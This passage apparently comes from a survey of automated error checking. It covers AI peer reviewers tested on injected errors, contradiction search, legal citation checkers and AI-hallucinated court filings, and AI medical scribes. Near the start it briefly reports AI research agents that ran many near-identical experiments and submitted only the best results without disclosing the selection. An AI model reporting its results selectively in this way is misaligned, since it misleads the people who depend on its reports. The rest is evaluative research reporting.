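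Astra judged its own papers along with its rivals', so its lead would be doubtful on its scores alone. Opus 5.5 also found the fewest integrity problems in the OpenAI agents' papers, although Anthropic makes it, and the rule-based checker ranked the same two agents highest. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, but with 30 submissions this could be chance.

Most of these errors are preventable. The researchers suggest that agents give every saved result a descriptive label and insert numbers into the text directly from the result files instead of retyping them. A report could also store the query that produces each number. These practices would not stop an agent from choosing which results to report. *Beyond fabrication* describes a separate evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset,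 with little or no mention of the selection. Each number could pass a tracing test, so a checker would need the record of all the runs to see what the agent had left out.

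## Contradictions and faulty reasoning in scientific papers

Checks that take one sentence, reference or number at a time can miss errors in how sentences relate to each other. Two sentences may each match their source but contradict each other, or both may be true but fail to justify the conclusion. Suppose the heat pump report says that tenants who volunteered for a trial saved $300 a year and that the city has 8,000 rented flats. It concludes that a citywide programme would save tenants $2.4 million a year. Both facts and the multiplication are correct, but people who expect to save a lot are more likely to volunteer, so other tenants would probably save less.

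*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a contradiction and a faulty inference in published AI papers. One paper reports 500 optimisation steps per run on page 5 but 1,000 in a table on page 10. Another correctly states that two matrices are positive semidefinite (roughly, the matrix version of a number that isn't negative) but wrongly infers that their product must be too.

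### 44,850 pairs of claims

If each of the heat pump report's 300 factual sentences makes one claim, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of claims that might disagree. A report twice as long would have 179,700 pairs, about four times as many. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) classes the search for contradictory claims as a task that grows with the square of the number of claims. In one of its examples, a model has to find three contradictory pairs among 56 medical claims, which form 1,540 pairs. One claim is that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer, and another is that it increases the risk.

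At one cent per comparison, checking all 44,850 pairs would cost about $450. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a checker that wrongly flags only 1% of consistent pairs would raise almost 450 of them.

Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that involve three or more statements. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes a test with 700 memos, 15 of which conflict with the rest. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another schedules her class for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. Any two of these memos can be true together, but all three can't. The heat pump report has about 4.5 million sets of three claims, too many to check one by one.

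Checkers use several shortcuts. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes a system for legal documents in which a fast filter, similar to a search engine, first picks out pairs of sentences that might conflict. A small model then classifies each pair, and a large language model examines only those classified as contradictory or uncertain. People check the pairs that remain. If such a filter kept the 20 closest matches for each claim in the heat pump report, it would leave at most 6,000 pairs. But it could discard a contradiction if the report used "rented flats" on one page and "tenanted dwellings" on another.

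Another shortcut is to read the document once and put its statements into a table. *LongHarness Bench* recommends this over searching separately for evidence on each suspicious claim. In the heat pump report, the row for the number of rented flats would contain both 8,000 and 5,000, so the contradiction would be obvious. A table also helps with contradictions among three statements, since a program can combine its rows.

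A checker can also show a model many claims at once and ask for a one-word verdict, "consistent" or "inconsistent", as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) does. Splitting the 300 claims into ten groups of 30 and showing the model each pair of groups together takes 45 calls and covers every pair of claims. This works only if the model compares all 60 claims in each call with one another.

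Most AI reviewers of scientific papers give a model the whole paper and ask it to find faults. This is cheap to run, but nobody can tell which statements the model compared, so testing is the only way to find out how well the method works.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, on papers with and without injected errors. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, none longer than 20 pages and all newer than the models' training data. Each paper had a clean copy and three copies with four injected errors each. An AI model proposed the errors, and a program accepted an edit only if the original wording occurred exactly once in the file and the edited paper still compiled.

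Each paper had three copies with injected errors. Every copy contained one error of each of four types, and across the three copies each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. This gave 12 errors per paper and 357 in total, since one paper had too few equations for three of its errors.

| Error type | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure from a cited paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited upper limit on energy becomes a lower limit |
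| Numbers | The abstract gives 0.35 where the body gives 0.34 | The abstract has 140 galaxies where the body has 14 |
| Mathematics | A plus sign in a minor term becomes a minus | A formula adds quantities with incompatible units |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says the computing cost grows steeply, but the body says it grows mildly |

Three models from different companies judged, by majority vote, whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers judged 132 of these cases, all from one paper, without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models counted the error as found and the researcher did not. The detection rates may therefore be slightly too high.

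Six of the twelve systems each made a single call to one of three models, using either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a detailed prompt of almost 6,000 words. Two were Claude Code, one with each prompt, and could run programs and download papers. Three were public reviewing tools. The last was Skepthical, which combines several models with separate modules for citations, mathematics and numbers. The table leaves out the public tools and Claude Code with the short prompt. Its last two columns give the share of each system's flags on clean papers that the judges considered clearly false.

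| System | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61% | 81% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53% | 72% | 5% | 12% |
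| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37% | 51% | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61% | 73% | 4% | 7% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 3% | 4% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields, so it matters a great deal which AI reviewed a paper. The detailed prompt narrowed the gap by helping the weaker models most. Of the public tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 41% of the astrophysics errors, and two small models trained on past reviews caught less than 3% in either field.

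Running code helped in astrophysics. With the detailed prompt, a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the number errors and 55% of the mathematical ones. Claude Code, which uses the same model, wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 91% and 71%. The difference was not significant in machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and calculations to check. With the one-sentence prompt, however, Claude Code wrote no scripts and caught fewer errors than the single call in both fields.

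Fetching the cited papers helped most with catching citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to download and read the sources it checks, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53%, but the single models did about as well without opening any papers, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both caught 58%. This is partly because more of the machine learning errors could be spotted from memory by an informed reader, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics). Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this explains only about a quarter of the single models' improvement over astrophysics, and think the rest comes from the models knowing the machine learning literature better. Models probably know sources on housing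 in one city less well, as with the astrophysics papers, so a checker for the heat pump report should fetch them.

Even Skepthical's citation module checks only a sample of each paper's statements, at most ten important ones and then up to three more that look suspicious. It usually missed citation errors because it had not selected the statements containing them. The mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics, while the models that read the whole paper found most of the 31.

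The overall rates make contradictions between sections look easier to find than they were. The "clear" general errors include methods that don't match the results, broken cross-references and evidence that appears nowhere else in the paper. Excluding the two small models, the systems caught an average of 41% of these errors in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning. They caught more of the "subtle" general errors (54% and 71%), which were mostly typos and similar slips.

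The low false alarm figures are shares of flags, whereas the reference checkers' false alarm rates are shares of sound items. The figures also don't count doubtful flags as false. The judges often disagreed about which flags were false, and no person checked their decisions. Mathematical flags were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

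Skepthical's lead in detection also depends on what it is compared with. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a 471-word prompt that only listed the kinds of error to look for, it caught 69% of errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical. But 17% of its flags in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were false. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single call cost around 50 cents and took a minute or two. The extra money mainly buys fewer false alarms, which is worth it if a person has to check every flag.

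### Reviews that don't cross-check

Two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, did much worse in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). They were tested on 145 errors injected into 55 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference. Each paper still contained evidence against the errors injected into it. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures raised this to 22.2%.

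Neither model noticed any edit that reversed the direction of an effect, for example by saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. When Alharbi supplied the figures along with the text, the models found fewer errors but gave higher scores. When they had only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they had never seen. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including the rejected ones, which human reviewers had given an average of 3.4.

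Alharbi's conclusion that current language models are unsuitable for screening papers is too broad. It rests on two models released by early 2025, and GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the number errors in the other benchmark with a one-sentence prompt. The effect of the instruction probably carries over to newer models, because most systems in that benchmark also caught more errors when the prompt told them what to look for.

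AI reviewers can also find an error but leave it out of the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one injected error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best caught 27%. Some of the errors it missed were in its investigation log but not in its review, so it is worth reading the log too, if the tool provides one.

### Injected errors and natural ones

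Injected errors are artificially easy for a checker to find because the rest of the paper stays as it was. If someone changes 8,000 flats to 5,000 on one page, 8,000 still appears on the other pages. But an author who wrongly believes that there are 5,000 flats will use that number everywhere, so a search for contradictions can't find the mistake.

How hard injected errors are to find also depends on who writes them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All eleven configurations together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from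 combining different systems. Combining them also leaves more to read, because every system adds its own comments. GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on the ten papers to catch its 71 errors, and Litvak didn't measure how many of its other comments were wrong.

Litvak also spread the errors evenly over 62 categories, although nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. A score of 71 out of 100 is too high for real papers if models are bad at finding the most common kinds of error, and could be too low if the most common errors are simple mismatches.

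AI reviewers can find naturally occurring contradictions in papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected comments from 45 scientists on AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. In one paper, an AI reviewer noticed that numbers reported in the wrong order produced a physiologically impossible value. In another, only one reviewer questioned why a device with "no passivation" (no protective layer) had a coating of parylene, a protective plastic. These cases don't show how many contradictions the reviewers missed.

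### Errors in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to estimate how many errors are in published papers. One call to the model lists the objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second call rechecks each one, removes apparent false alarms, and labels a mistake potentially substantive if it could change the results or mislead a typical reader. The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper.

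An automated checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. The share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake was 24% at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics.

The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Of these, they labeled 86 as substantive and the checker labeled 76, with 62 in both groups. False alarms often came from faulty text extraction or unusual notation. In one paper, the conversion from PDF dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, so the checker reported the formula as wrong.

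The 83% is good evidence that most flags are real, but the people who checked the flags had also built the tool, and they chose only papers that it had flagged for a potentially substantive mistake. If the 83% held for all the papers, they would average about 3.9 confirmed mistakes each. The true number is probably higher, because the tool found only 60% of 90 errors inserted into five other papers. At that rate there would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper, though natural errors may be easier or harder to find.

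Some of the substantive mistakes are serious. One paper's proof used a formula that doesn't apply to the kind of policy it covered, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Other mistakes, like the conflicting numbers of optimisation steps, would mislead few readers.

The number of flagged mistakes per paper also rose, from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025 and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS changed its rules on appendices during this period, but the number still rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The papers may be getting worse, but they may also contain more formulas and numbers per page, which the researchers didn't measure.

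### Google's Paper Assistant Tool and the arXiv claim

Author corrections and withdrawals are another source of natural errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) used them to build SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. They started from withdrawn arXiv papers and PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept only errors that a comment located precisely, that a reader could see without outside data, and that the paper's authors had admitted. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models they tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

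*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool, PAT, on part of SPOT. PAT divides a paper into overlapping segments, such as the theory or the experiments, and assigns more computing to the harder ones. A separate agent examines each segment and can refer to the full paper. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google searches to catch invented papers and theorems.

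SPOT's 26 mathematics and computer science papers with equation or proof errors contain 29 such errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In a pure mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

From these results, Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a single model call would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers before submission, and that PAT would have caught nearly all of them. They suggest that arXiv could run such a check on every submission.

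The claim is plausible for these 26 papers, but uncertain. With only 29 errors, the single call's result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 38% to 72%. Son and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards so that the models of the time would not have seen them in training, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer and may have seen some of them together with their authors' explanations of what was wrong. The claim also depends on the authors believing the warning.

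The claim can't be extended to arXiv as a whole, because the selection of papers favours the checker. Someone had already found and located every error in SPOT from the paper alone, so the benchmark omits errors that no reader has noticed and those that show up only in the data or code. The subset also leaves out duplicated figures, which make up 27 of the 91 errors and of which o3 found none. Progress since o3 therefore looks larger than it is, because Jayaram and colleagues compare the 55.2% on the subset with o3's 21.1% on the whole benchmark. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 found 63% when given four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also acknowledge using a more lenient grader.

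False alarms are a bigger problem for the proposal, and the paper gives no false alarm figure for either system on SPOT. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions contain an error serious enough to need a correction or withdrawal, and a single call catches 11 of them. If it warned of a potentially substantive mistake in 30% of all papers, roughly the rate of Bianchi and colleagues' checker, authors would receive about 300 warnings. Only 11 would be about errors the proposal is meant to catch. Many of the others would point to real but smaller mistakes, and some would be wrong.

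That is acceptable if only the author sees the warning, since the author knows the paper and can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes. It would be a poor basis for rejecting submissions, because someone would have to settle each dispute. Settling one can take days for a long proof, unless the author has also written the proof in a formal language that a machine can check.

Google offered PAT, running on an earlier Gemini model, to authors before the STOC and ICML conference deadlines, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, more than 90% found it mostly or very helpful. One wrote that it had found a bug the authors had missed for months, which forced them to change and add seven or eight pages. But only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors who liked the tool may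 also have been more likely to respond, so the shares among all authors could be lower.

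## Legal drafts

A brief is a written argument that asks a court to rule for one side, and it relies heavily on earlier court decisions. Lawyers look up these decisions in their own databases, and courts can penalise lawyers for errors. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

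### Five checks on one citation

Suppose the city in the heat pump example orders landlords to replace their heaters, and a landlord sues. The city's AI-drafted brief contains this passage, which cites an invented case: "A city may require landlords to replace working heaters. Harlan v. Dunmore, 12 Ex. 345, 351 (2018) ('a heater need not be broken to be replaced')." According to the citation, the decision starts on page 345 of volume 12 of a reporter, a published series of decisions, and the quotation is on page 351. Lawyers call the second page number a pincite.

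| Check | What software can look up | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Whether Harlan v. Dunmore starts on page 345 of volume 12 | Very little, if the database is complete |
| The quotation is exact | Whether the decision contains these words, and on which page | Whether a small difference changes the meaning |
| The case holds what the brief claims | Which passages discuss heaters | Whether the court actually decided this point |
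| The case is still good law | Whether a higher court reversed the decision | Whether a later decision weakens this particular point |
| The brief leaves out no adverse authority | Other decisions on similar facts | Whether any of them goes against the city and binds this court |

A court's holding covers only what the court had to decide to settle the dispute. If the heater in Harlan was broken, the court's remark about working heaters was an aside, and later courts don't have to follow it. The citation would then pass a lookup and an exact quotation check but still mislead the judge.

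Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that records how later decisions treated it. The best known are Shepard's and KeyCite. A citator doesn't check what the brief says about the case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a KeyCite search won't catch a real case cited for the wrong point. A warning about a whole decision also doesn't show which of its points a later court rejected. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a newer AI citator that works on a passage the user selects, though the description comes from the company that sells it.

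Finding a missing case is harder, but it matters because American lawyers must tell the court about binding decisions directly against their position if the other side hasn't.

### Looking up cases in court records

Free Law Project, a nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. Its Citation Lookup page finds the case for one citation at a time. To check a whole brief, developers can use an interface that matches every citation against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. People who draft with an AI assistant can connect it to CourtListener so it can search for real cases while it writes. Free Law Project is also building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

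Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, says that Citation Lookup shows only that a case exists and where to read it. She recommends reading the case carefully to see whether it supports the point, and having a lawyer who knows the client look for weak arguments.

A citation lookup also has to compare case names. A brief in Abbey v. United States, written before language models were in wide use, cited Vela v. City of Houston as volume 216, page 659 of its reporter instead of volume 276. If some other case starts at page 659 of volume 216, a program that checks only whether the citation exists will miss the error.

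A failed lookup doesn't prove a case is invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, note that many American opinions are available only on the paid services Westlaw and Lexis, and some aren't even there. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers most court opinions from every Canadian jurisdiction, but it didn't allow AI agents to search it when they wrote the paper.

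### An independent test

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also ran the most informative independent test of automatic legal checking. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts. They injected five types of error into real briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were using AI widely. They also included 300 AI-written descriptions of cases, checked by hand against Westlaw. In the best result they report, OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the errors. That was nearly 20 percentage points more than the same model caught without searches.

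| Injected error | Caught by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't word for word | 82.6% |
| The pincite is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on pincites because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would have the same problem. But it found more than ten errors that lawyers had missed in the original briefs, such as "over" for "of" in a quotation.

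The published summary of the test gives no false alarm rate, which is a serious gap. The test also covers models, so its results can't be applied to commercial products.

The legal website LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors that courts have found, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). About 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Of 100 such errors, a plain lookup would catch at most the 53 invented cases. The GPT-5 agent would catch about 91 if it did as well on these as on the injected errors.

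This probably makes both methods look better than they are, because an invented case is the easiest error for a judge to notice, and the data leave out errors that nobody noticed. The mix of errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If lawyers start to run lookups on every brief, most of the remaining errors will be of these two kinds.

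### Commercial checkers

*Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's July 2026 column for the ABA Journal, describes seven products that check citations. Black works for a company that sells legal software. The table gives the checks she lists for each product.

| Product | What it is supposed to check | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Clearbrief | Citations to cases and to the evidence in the lawsuit | Part of a subscription |
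| Beyond Assure | Invented citations, formatting, and whether the case fits the text | Part of a subscription |
| RealityCheck | Invented citations, misquotations, wrong holdings and mischaracterised cases | Part of a subscription |
| CaseRead | Invented case citations | Free |
| CiteCheck AI | Whether cited cases are valid | Five free documents |
| CiteSentinel | Whether cited cases are valid | From $19.99 a document |
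| GroundTruth | Cited authorities, against public records and court documents | Free |

As Black describes them, none of the seven tools checks whether a case is still good law or whether the brief omits a contrary one. She also doesn't mention that CiteCheck AI, when it came out, didn't check citations to statutes, regulations or law review articles, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025).

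No independent test of any of these products appears to have been published. Black advises buyers to ask about accuracy but gives no figures. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes a preview of RealityCheck, offered by the company's founder, on a brief that a law firm had already admitted contained hallucinations. A single brief with known errors shows what the product's output looks like, but not how often it misses an error or flags a sound citation.

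Vendors' claims about their products deserve some suspicion. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, compared legal software companies' statements about hallucinations over time and found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). In The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, the founder of Clearbrief says her product can't hallucinate because it follows fixed rules and can't write new text. This may well be true, but a rule-based program can still miss an error or raise a false alarm, as the rule-based reference checkers for scholarly papers do.

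A law firm could cheaply run its own test by planting 20 errors of the kinds it worries about in a few briefs it filed before 2022, then counting the errors caught and the sound citations flagged. Catching all 20 would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 86%, but the firm would learn more from this test than from any of the product descriptions.

Georgia Tech published an open tool, the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, in October 2026. Two master's students built it on Mellea, IBM's open-source framework for controlling language models. The tool extracts the case citations from a document, then checks that each case is real and supports the text. Developers write rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and Mellea reruns the model until the output meets them. These rules can enforce the form of the answer, but they can't ensure that the model interprets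 the case correctly.

The students tested the tool on 26 public court filings that contained false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) doesn't state how many of the false citations it caught or how many sound ones it flagged, so the tool's accuracy can't be compared with the GPT-5 agent's. The team released the code and a test dataset, though, so outsiders can measure both. Mellea can also work with small models that run on a laptop, which would let a lawyer check a confidential draft without uploading it.

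### The Stanford study and what came after

Many articles about legal AI still rely on a study that Stanford researchers released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. It tested leading AI tools for legal research, which search a database before they answer. The tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Daily Record cites a figure of 17% for specialised tools in the present tense, but the study is now best treated as historical, since vendors have had two years to replace the models behind these tools. It also tested answers to research questions, so it doesn't show how well any product checks a finished brief.

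None of the newer studies repeats it on current commercial research tools. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, has tested how well models write briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A citator would catch only the last of these errors.

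Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier models. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would contain two or three hallucinated ones on average. Newer models may do better.

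There is also evidence that specialised tools still fail. Entries from April 2026 in Charlotin's database list CoCounsel and LexisNexis products as the tools behind filings with invented cases. These entries don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sound filings lawyers prepared with the same products.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, and Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

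The increase seems to have stopped. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports a fall in the second and third quarters. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

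The decline is uncertain because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The database held about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by decision date, subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026, so about 230 of these, or a quarter, were added after 2025 ended. Late additions could erase the drop of 86 cases between the first and third quarters of 2026. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about errors that no longer surprise them.

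Charlotin's more general point, that the problem is small, has better support. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. This counts only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true rate must be higher, perhaps much higher. Charlotin develops a citation checker called PelAIkan, so he has little commercial reason to play the problem down.

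Still, a small share of all cases can heavily burden the courts that handle them. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem showed "no sign of abating", although its main evidence was an earlier count from the same database.

### Errors that appear after the check

In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented in a brief a lawyer had used Anthropic's Claude to write. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

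The check of the draft worked, but the model that had invented the first quotations then replaced that draft with new text, which nobody checked.

In Maryland, a federal judge ordered two law partners to explain what she called "rampant citation issues" in several briefs. According to The Daily Record, the lawyers told the court that they had researched the cases in Westlaw, and that a closed AI system had introduced the errors when they used it to edit the briefs. This is the most favourable explanation for them. If it is right, a check before the editing would have found nothing wrong.

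Even a brief filed to fix such errors can contain new ones. In June 2026, Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing fake cases, had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place. That edit would improve the brief's score on a quotation check, because it would contain fewer quotations to test, but the brief would be just as misleading.

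A check therefore applies only to the version checked. The simplest precaution is to run the checker on the final file before it goes to the court. If that takes too long, ordinary software can compare the final file with the checked one and list every change. In the Maryland briefs, such a comparison would have shown each altered quotation. In Louisiana it would have shown the new quotations, but somebody would still have had to look them up in the decisions.

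### Reading every case

American courts expect lawyers to do more than run a checker. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. It wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally "read and verified", according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. Lawyers are also responsible for work they sign but didn't write. A Kansas judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other three had signed without checking.

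Because of this duty, AI saves lawyers much less time than it could. It can shorten the work of finding cases and writing the text, but the lawyer must still read each case, which takes ten hours if a brief cites 40 cases and each takes 15 minutes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones that can take longer to verify. A lawyer can limit this by telling the model to cite only the few cases each point needs. Black thinks some firms may find the old way of researching and drafting cheaper once they include the cost of the software.

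A checker still helps a lawyer who has to read everything, because it can remove invented cases before she searches for them and point her to the relevant passages. But she shouldn't skip the cases it passes, because the GPT-5 agent missed about one in six cases that didn't support the point they were cited for, and the court would hold her responsible for those too.

Unlike the heat pump report, briefs have the safeguard of an opponent with a strong reason to find mistakes. When the co-founder of CiteSentinel asked fellow lawyers about his idea, almost all said they didn't need it for their own briefs but would use it on the other side's. Black reports that a New York appeals judge recently criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about his opponent's fake citations. But this safeguard can fail. In Mississippi, a federal judge sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case for citing cases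 that don't exist.

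## What a document leaves out

Opposing lawyers will usually point out a contrary decision that a brief left out, but most documents have no opponent to do this. Every report leaves out nearly everything that could be said about its subject, so an omission here means only the absence of something a competent reader needed to draw the right conclusion.

Suppose the heat pump report contains this passage: "In a 2024 trial in 60 of the city's rented flats, heat pumps saved tenants an average of $300 over the year. Eight in ten tenants said their flats were more comfortable. The council should subsidise heat pumps in rented homes." Both factual sentences are true and match their sources, and a truth check skips the recommendation because it is an opinion. But the passage leaves out that the tenants paid a discounted electricity price that ended with the trial. At the ordinary price, they would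 have saved $60.

A claim-by-claim checker can't catch the missing discount, because no sentence in the report mentions it. A stronger model or a longer search for each claim wouldn't help, because the checker already judges every claim correctly. SmoothScore would also miss the discount if only the electricity company's price list mentioned it and the report didn't cite that list. *DRBench Pro* (2026) therefore treats coverage, meaning whether relevant information is missing, separately from whether the claims have support.

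### 1,284 candidate omissions

AI scribes are programs that turn a medical consultation into a draft note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors. Claude Opus 5 read each note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

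Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then compared each candidate with the note and the transcript. They were told to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 candidates, or 10.5%, and 31% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. The rate varied widely between types of error, as these eight of the twelve categories show.

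| Type of candidate error | Candidates | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| Note contradicts itself | 341 | 26 | 7.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

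A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. To confirm an omission, the reviewer has to decide that the fact belonged in the note, and can't determine that from the transcript. The other two error types at the bottom of the table also depend on judgment. The panel confirmed all three at a seventh to a fifth of the rate for wrong doses.

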